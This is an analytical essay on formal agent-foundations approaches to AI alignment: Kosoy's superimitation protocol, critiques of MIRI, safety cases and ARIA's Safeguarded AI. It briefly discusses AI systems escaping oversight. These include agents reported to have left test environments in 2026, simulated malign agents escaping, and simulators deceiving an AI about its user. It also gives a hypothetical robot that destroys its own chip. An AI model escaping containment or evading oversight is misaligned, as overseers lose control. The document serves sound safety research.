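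Kosoy has since renamed the protocol *computational superimitation* and renamed infra-Bayesian physicalism *formal computational realism*. She now thinks that a physical theory has no meaning without beliefs about computations, which makes "physicalism" a misleading name.

### Mistaking somebody else for the user

A critic of PreDCA suggested that simulators could respond to the AI faster than the user did by changing details too small for the AI to notice. The AI would then mistake them for its user. Kosoy replied that a convincing simulation has to compute everything the AI can see, including the user's answers. The simulation could delay those answers only slightly, so the user would still be within the protocol's threshold for response time. If the simulators were within it too, the AI would find two users and discard the hypothesis.

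She was more worried that a simulation might contain only a rough copy of the user, good enough to fool the AI but too crude to register as an agent. She suggested that the AI could accept rough copies as users, but that would make the detector less strict, which is also risky. Kosoy warns that the room must contain no other agents and that the threshold must be right, or else "we are risking the AI version of 'The Fly'", the film in which a scientist's machine merges him with an insect.

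The same critic questioned whether the bridge transform finds people at all. Suppose program $P$ searches for a proof that a mathematical theory is consistent. Program $Q$ simulates a person wired to a machine that searches for a contradiction in the theory and shocks the person if it finds one. $Q$ outputs whether the person screams. If exactly one search will succeed in time, the output of either program reveals the output of the other. A world that runs only $P$ therefore also reveals $Q$'s output, so the transform might count a suffering person who isn't there.

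Kosoy answered that a world containing a real or simulated person also fixes the results of many other computations, such as everything the person says and does. A world that runs only $P$ fixes none of these, so the transform does not find a person in it. This answer resolves the example, and the critic accepted it. It also shows that the protocol places a heavy demand on the theory, which has to recognize a person from a pattern of mathematical facts.

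### Human values and the monotonicity principle

Under the monotonicity principle, running more computations can never increase an agent's loss, so an AI that obeyed it could not fully adopt human values. In 2023 Kosoy saw three ways to respond:

- People are physicalists too, and their values would obey the principle after enough reflection.
- People are dualistic agents, and the AI translates their values into a form that obeys the principle. This would lose any wish that a computation should not run, which Kosoy hoped would rarely matter.
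- The AI treats the user, instead of itself, as the agent with a special place in the world. Kosoy calls such an AI *transcartesian*.

The conservative bridge transform, which Kosoy describes as a seemingly satisfactory solution, has since removed the principle. But the transform does not settle whether people are physicalist agents, and the agreement conjecture applies to the user only if she is one.

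A transcartesian AI avoids that question but loses the resistance to acausal attacks that motivated physicalism. Its hypotheses need a bridge rule for the user, so it can accept a simulation hypothesis that a physicalist would find unlikely. Kosoy argues that this is not a failure of alignment, since the user would find the same hypothesis compelling. That is correct by her criterion, but attackers who had deceived both the user and the AI would control the AI even though it was aligned with the user.

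Other critics object that people do not have utility functions. Kosoy answers that the sun's centre of mass is not exactly defined either, because nobody can say which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers still use the concept successfully. She adds that any talk of choosing a good AI design already assumes that people have values and choose according to them. The analogy with the sun works as long as the imprecision is too small to matter, as it is in astronomy. But an AI that pursues an inferred utility function much more effectively than the user could may turn a small error into a large one. Kosoy recognizes a version of this problem when she notes that, for any imperfect agent, errors of inference might cancel the benefit of better optimization.

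Inferring an agent's utility function from its behaviour is hard even when the agent is perfect. Kosoy conjectured that the behaviour of an AIXI agent with a known prior determines its utility function, apart from minor differences. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

### The cost of searching for hypotheses

Taken literally, the protocol requires the AI to examine every agent in every possible world. Kosoy regards it as a specification of what the AI should optimize, which a practical algorithm would only approximate. She does not yet know what that algorithm would look like. Her plan begins with models that need only be computable, then tightens the limits on memory and time. Even the "semi-realistic" stage near the end involves a system that people could build if all other AI development stopped and they had a hundred years.

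The critic doubted that any practical procedure could search such a vast space of hypotheses and still exclude every malign one. Kosoy replied that cryptographers face a vast space of attacks too, and have protocols that resist all of them under stated assumptions. She hopes for a theorem of the same kind. But cryptographers start from a precise definition of what the attacker can do, and no such definition exists yet for the acausal attack.

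Another reader objected that an unwanted agent with its own goals could arise inside the complex shortcuts a realistic AI would use to find good hypotheses, and not only as one of the hypotheses. Kosoy answered that the AI would use an algorithm backed by a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it converges to the correct hypothesis.

### Learning without experiments on the world

Kosoy's later account of learning weakens that answer. It guarantees only that the agent learns about mathematics, not that it finds the correct physical hypothesis, because some experiments on the world cannot be undone.

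The *Simulator* is a computer that runs whatever programs it receives. The *Learner* chooses programs for it, such as rough simulations of possible plans, and studies the results. The *Controller* is connected to the outside world. During a training phase of $\tau$ steps, the Learner works with the Simulator without access to outside observations. The Learner then writes the program that the Controller runs during deployment.

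The agent has a fixed prior over physics, which specifies what the world would be like for each way that mathematics might turn out. It also has a class of hypotheses $\Theta$ about mathematics. Let $\mu$ be the Learner's rule for every length of training. In simplified notation, the learning condition is

$$\sum_{\tau<N} L_\tau(\mu) \;\le\; \sum_{\tau<N}\Big(\min_{\pi} L_\tau(\mu,\pi) + q_\tau\,\varepsilon(\Theta,N)\Big).$$

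$L_\tau(\mu)$ is the expected loss after $\tau$ steps of training if $\Theta$ is true, and $L_\tau(\mu,\pi)$ is the loss if the Learner switches to policy $\pi$ for that length of training only. The minimum is the loss that someone who already knew $\Theta$ could achieve. The regret term $\varepsilon(\Theta,N)$ must shrink to zero as $N$ grows. The factor $q_\tau$ is the weight of worlds that contain the agent. Without it, the agent could meet the condition merely because it rarely exists.

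An agent that meets this condition comes to plan almost as well as its prior over physics allows. Suppose a robot loses 0.5 per step and is considering dropping an anvil on its chip. It assigns a prior probability of 99 per cent to physics in which its loss then falls to 0.4, and 1 per cent to physics in which the world stops running its program, which counts as a loss of 1. It has learned accurately from simulations in training what each physics implies. It calculates an expected loss of 0.406 after the drop, which is less than 0.5, so it drops the anvil. The robot still meets the condition, because an agent with the same prior and perfect knowledge of mathematics would have done the same. The deployed program can respond to what it observes, but it is not guaranteed to discover the true physics in time. Under this definition, the robot's safety therefore depends on how much weight its prior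 gives to the fatal physics.

The definition ignores side effects that could be serious. A program might exploit a flaw in the Simulator's hardware, or might be a simulation of someone suffering. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that an AI that is certain its computations have no side effects could simulate a malign agent that then escapes. Kosoy thinks this is unlikely during training, when nothing inside the system can observe the outside world and learn how to attack it. She hopes that designers can give the AI a prior that makes it cautious about harmful programs but not so cautious that it runs no programs at all.

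### The missing theorems

For superimitation to provide a safety guarantee, Kosoy and her colleagues would have to prove at least four things:

1. A practical algorithm meets the learning condition, with a known rate at which its regret shrinks.
2. The agreement conjecture holds under precise assumptions, including a limit on how far the AI's prior may differ from the user's. Kosoy notes that this difference matters when mistakes are irreversible.
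3. In every hypothesis that carries noticeable weight, the AI either identifies the right user or discards the hypothesis.
4. The inferred utility function is close enough to the user's that optimizing it strongly still gives a result she would accept.

All the proofs would have to be correct, since an error in any one of them could leave a capable agent working for the wrong person or towards the wrong goal. People would then have to check that the assumptions hold for a real machine, including that its hardware resists interference from the programs it runs and that the user is the only agent in the room.

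Work on these theorems is at an early stage. Kosoy's funding proposal for her research group, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists physicalist superimitation as one candidate protocol. The group works mainly on the underlying theory of learning, agents that reason about their own computations, and interactions between several agents.

Kosoy has also said that her group would build a superintelligent system on this basis only after developing the theory much further and testing its assumptions on scaled-down models. It would go ahead without stronger validation only if other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. She supports a global moratorium that would also bind her own group.

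## Whether developers and safety programmes use these formalisms

Kosoy's protocols specify systems that nobody can build yet. Since at least 2016, funders and other researchers have been asking whether theories of this kind will ever help the people who build AI. Much of that argument was about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a line of research called highly reliable agent design. This research aimed for a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and decide. It included naturalized induction, decision theory for agents that have copies or are predicted by others, and the problem of hypotheses in which somebody is simulating the agent. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, call it one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

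### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an organization that recommends grants, had to decide how much money to recommend for MIRI. MIRI sent it four papers and one unpublished result that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each paper in detail. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and how it could make advanced AI safer.

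The reviewers generally found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for one by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on proof software that reasons about itself. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers mostly doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing risks from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That judgement matters most today because deep learning now produces the most capable AI systems.

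The review is indirect evidence about the theories in the earlier sections. Four of the five results were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that take too much computation to check, and none was about reflective oracles. Infra-Bayesianism did not exist yet, although one of the papers was an early draft by Kosoy on approximation algorithms, which got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy had also asked for work by newer staff, partly to avoid conflicts of interest over older papers that Christiano might have helped to write. That would have counted against including *Reflective Oracles*, which he co-wrote.

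MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. If that was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the work, but a funder also had no easy way to tell good work of this kind from bad.

Open Philanthropy recommended \$500,000, after considering a grant of \$1.5 million a year for two years. It said it was funding MIRI at all because it was unsure of its own judgement, few other people were working on the problem, and MIRI had been one of the first groups to explain why aligning AI with human values would be hard. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a further \$3.75 million over three years and repeated the reservations about the research.

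### Dewey's 10 per cent

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) agreed that AIXI is an unsatisfying description of how an AI system should reason, agreed with most of MIRI's complaints about it, and accepted that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But even if MIRI's research became mature and little other alignment research took place, he gave it only about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems when advanced AI first became possible. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after taking other research into account.

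He knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it. AIXI was the obvious candidate, and two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI promised.

Dewey also suspected that practical approximations would lose most of the properties that make the ideal attractive. For example, a theorem that needs a reflective oracle's final answers does not carry over to a program that stops searching for them early. Even where an approximation exists in principle, it may explain little. Someone could describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor and still learn nothing about how the network works or when it will fail.

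Dewey counted the lack of enthusiasm among AI researchers as further evidence. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style and its distance from universities had put them off. He believed something similar had happened with MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was a significant advance in philosophy although few professional philosophers had taken it up. But a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory closely supported it, and he had no comparable endorsement from AI researchers for agent design.

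Dewey thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which accounts for the drop from 20 to 10 per cent. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. Such a system could also learn to recognize unfamiliar situations and consult people before acting. If the lack of a deeper theory turned out to be dangerous, Dewey expected that early failures would probably reveal this while there was still time to respond, except for failures that appear only in very capable systems.

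One commenter objected that this alternative might seem better only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. Christiano, whose work had inspired it, replied that it was concrete enough to criticize easily, and that ideal predictors have reliability problems much like those of machine learning. He thought this was a reason to work on the problems both approaches share rather than on decision theory, self-reference or agents that are part of nature.

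Another commenter wanted theoretical papers to describe experiments that could prove them wrong. For this, Dewey suggested that researchers try to use MIRI's theory to work out how a system like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, might fail. AlphaGo has to estimate the results of searches that would take too much computation to finish, which is a form of uncertainty about mathematics. If researchers had succeeded, Dewey would have raised his estimate.

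### What the theory was supposed to do

Soares, in a reply to Dewey's essay, accepted much of this account but rejected the idea that any small mistake leads to disaster. He did not expect an advanced AI system to need code that was free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a serious design flaw would most likely result in a system that didn't work. The next most likely result was that the developers would see the system was misaligned but not know how to fix it.

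Soares worried about early decisions that look minor but make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to the decision by the designers of the C programming language in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the beginning, which still causes security holes decades later. MIRI studied uncertainty about mathematics because any realistic reasoner has it, not because researchers had a particular accident in mind. Soares hoped the results would help show which designs make sense, as Bayesian arguments do in machine learning.

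This makes the theory's usefulness harder to judge. If its purpose is to help designers think clearly, it could succeed even if none of its theorems appear in developers' safety documents. But because there is no prediction to check, a failure could also go unnoticed.

Another commenter made a more testable comparison, between theories of agents and temporal logic. When several processes in a computer share the same data, they can overwrite each other's work or wait for each other forever. Engineers use temporal logic to state requirements such as "a process that asks for a resource will eventually get it", and then check a design against them. The logic is useful for this problem even though it leaves out the program's speed and user interface. A theory of agents might be useful in the same way for one part of an AI system. The comparison works best for systems whose rules people have written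 down. A neural network's decision rules come from training, so somebody would first have to find out what they are.

### MIRI's change of direction

MIRI eventually lost confidence in the research too. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, its new top priority was public communication and policy change. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development.

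MIRI (2024) announced in June that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. As AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly doubtful that this type of work would yield significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

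The decision was a judgement about time, and the announcement still called the problems among the most crucial that humanity faces. Soares had stated the problem of naturalized induction formally in 2015 and defended this kind of research in 2017, but he no longer expected it to be ready when people needed it. Anyone deciding what to rely on in the next few years therefore still has reason not to count on this research.

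In August 2024, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. Work on the theories has continued elsewhere. Wyeth and Hutter published their analysis of AIXI in 2025, and Appel and Kosoy published new regret bounds the same year. Kosoy's group works on the theory of learning that her safety proposals need. The 2025 framework for embedded agents by Meulemans and colleagues came from Google, so at least one large developer has paid researchers to work on the subject. However, that framework is theoretical and is not part of Google's procedure for deciding whether a model is safe. The infra-Bayesian program of 2026 was a proof of concept on very small problems.

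### What a safety case needs

Developers need a way to argue that a system is safe enough to release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses one method, the safety case, which is a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but their application to frontier AI is still new.

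A theorem about an ideal agent could be one step in such an argument. Suppose a developer wanted to use the theorem about BoMAI to argue that a system has no incentive to gain power outside its room. The developer would have to support at least four other claims:

- The system chooses its actions in the way BoMAI does.
- Hypotheses that reward outside influence really do need more memory than the true environment.
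- No information leaves the room until the episode is over.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

Engineers could at least investigate the last two claims by inspecting the building and the machine. The claim about how the system chooses is a much bigger obstacle for a trained neural network, because training does not make a network follow BoMAI's algorithm. The theorem therefore does not apply to the network, however well the room is built.

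The same difficulty applies to the embedded theories. To rely on the convergence theorem of Meulemans and colleagues, a developer would have to show that the system predicts with a mixture that includes the true universe. To rely on infra-Bayesian regret bounds, the developer would have to show that the system learns by an algorithm with such a bound, and that one of its partial hypotheses is true. Dropping the line between agent and environment makes a model more realistic about where the agent is, but no closer to how a trained network computes.

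Tests avoid this problem because they examine the real system. If a model has refused a certain kind of request in 10,000 trials, a developer can use that result without any theory of what the model is. The weakness is in inferring from the trials how the model will behave in later use. A theorem about agents would be most valuable for supporting that inference, if it applied.

Developers manage safety partly through organizational measures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers frontier models as defined in US state law and general-purpose models that the European Union's AI Act treats as a systemic risk. OpenAI bases its approach partly on emerging risk management standards such as ISO 42001, which sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI systems. Compliance with such a standard is evidence about the people and procedures around a model, which is different from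 a proof about what the model will do.

The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released to outside users. It also covers some internal uses, where a model might get around the mechanisms people use to oversee it. This risk overlaps with two of the five questions for a machine in the world, whether it will tamper with what it observes and whether it will let people correct it. The agents that left their test environments in 2026 showed that the risk is practical. An organization can respond by isolating its models better, monitoring them and limiting their access. These measures don't require a solution to naturalized induction, but like BoMAI, they rely on people to keep the boundary intact.

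### Safeguarded AI

Among large programmes, "guaranteed safe AI" probably comes closest to the ambition of these theories. The name covers proposals in which a checker tests what an AI system produces against a mathematical model of the world and a formal statement of what counts as safe. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme along these lines called Safeguarded AI. Ammann writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that its original aim in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could bring real economic benefits in business and in safety-critical areas.

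A world model of this kind could use sets of probability distributions (credal sets) to represent what its designers do not know, as infra-Bayesianism does. Using credal sets would not by itself make the AI system part of the modelled world. Kosoy's bandit theorems, for example, use them but keep the agent separate from its environment. To cover hardware damage or a changed policy, the model would also have to include the computer that runs the AI, and ideally the one that runs the checker.

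Leaving the computer that runs the AI out of the model matters more for some tasks than others. ARIA's industrial work includes efforts to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. A model for that purpose has to represent things like stocks and schedules, and leaving out the computer that does the planning probably does little harm. In cybersecurity, the computer that runs the AI may be a target, so a proof about a network that leaves out that computer could miss the easiest way to attack the network.

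ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is now moving towards cybersecurity. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. The programme therefore dropped its plan to invest in specialized AI systems that would use its mathematical tools, and decided instead to make the tools broader and more powerful so that the next generation of AI could build on them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI as cancelled. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann is the director.

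The new plan assumes that general AI systems will be good enough at mathematics to use the tools without special training. It also shifts responsibility for deciding whether a model includes the AI system to whoever writes the model, because a toolkit can only help people prove that a conclusion follows from it.

### Whether foundations have to come first

*What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), published in August 2026, is a long defence of agent foundations, the field to which most of these theories belong. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that good scientific theories apply far beyond the cases they were designed for, while improvements to one AI system may not carry over to a much more capable one. He thinks alignment research needs such theories because it has to work for systems that do not exist yet, and he considers agent foundations the only part of alignment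 research that consistently looks for them. Ngo dismissed agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety and took it up about two years before publishing this defence. He acknowledges that he has an interest in the outcome.

Ngo blames funders for the field's small size. By his account, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI less than a tenth of its AI safety money in 2017, while \$30 million went to OpenAI. He accuses Dewey of deferring to researchers who did not yet take the risks of advanced AI seriously. This is only partly fair. Dewey did count the field's lack of supporters among AI researchers against it, but he wrote that his biggest piece of evidence on that point was probably the assessment of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who he thought understood the importance of alignment. A commenter on Dewey's essay objected, more persuasively, that all four advisers either had a background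 in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it.

Some of Ngo's readers doubt that intelligence has a simple theory. One expected any such theory to need wildly unrealistic assumptions, and thought that studying human intelligence would be more relevant. Ngo replied that motion and the variety of living things also looked hopelessly complicated before Newton and Darwin, and that people who don't understand a subject can't easily tell whether it really is that complicated. He conceded that some fields have remained so.

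The history of science does not settle whether theory or working technology should come first. One reader pointed out that steam engines existed for more than a century before thermodynamics and gave scientists something to measure. Another answered that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research on heat, but agreed that Black was closer to an experimentalist than to a modern theorist. In both accounts, the people developing the theory could study real heat and real engines, and Newton could compare his laws with the orbits of planets. Theories of embedded agents have rarely been applied to working AI systems or checked against them. The argument that these theories will generalize would be much stronger if one of them first explained something about an existing system.

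A sharper criticism came from a reader who had contributed the main result behind a well-known paper on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other. He wrote that agent foundations has little connection to aligning the AI systems now under development. He called it an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, and left it to others to decide whether it deserves funding.

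Other readers asked whether a real theory of agents would help safety more than it helped people build powerful agents. Expected utility theory, for example, gave later researchers a clear notion of reward, which may have sped up reinforcement learning. Ngo believes conceptual work favours alignment, but he admitted he had not yet explained why.
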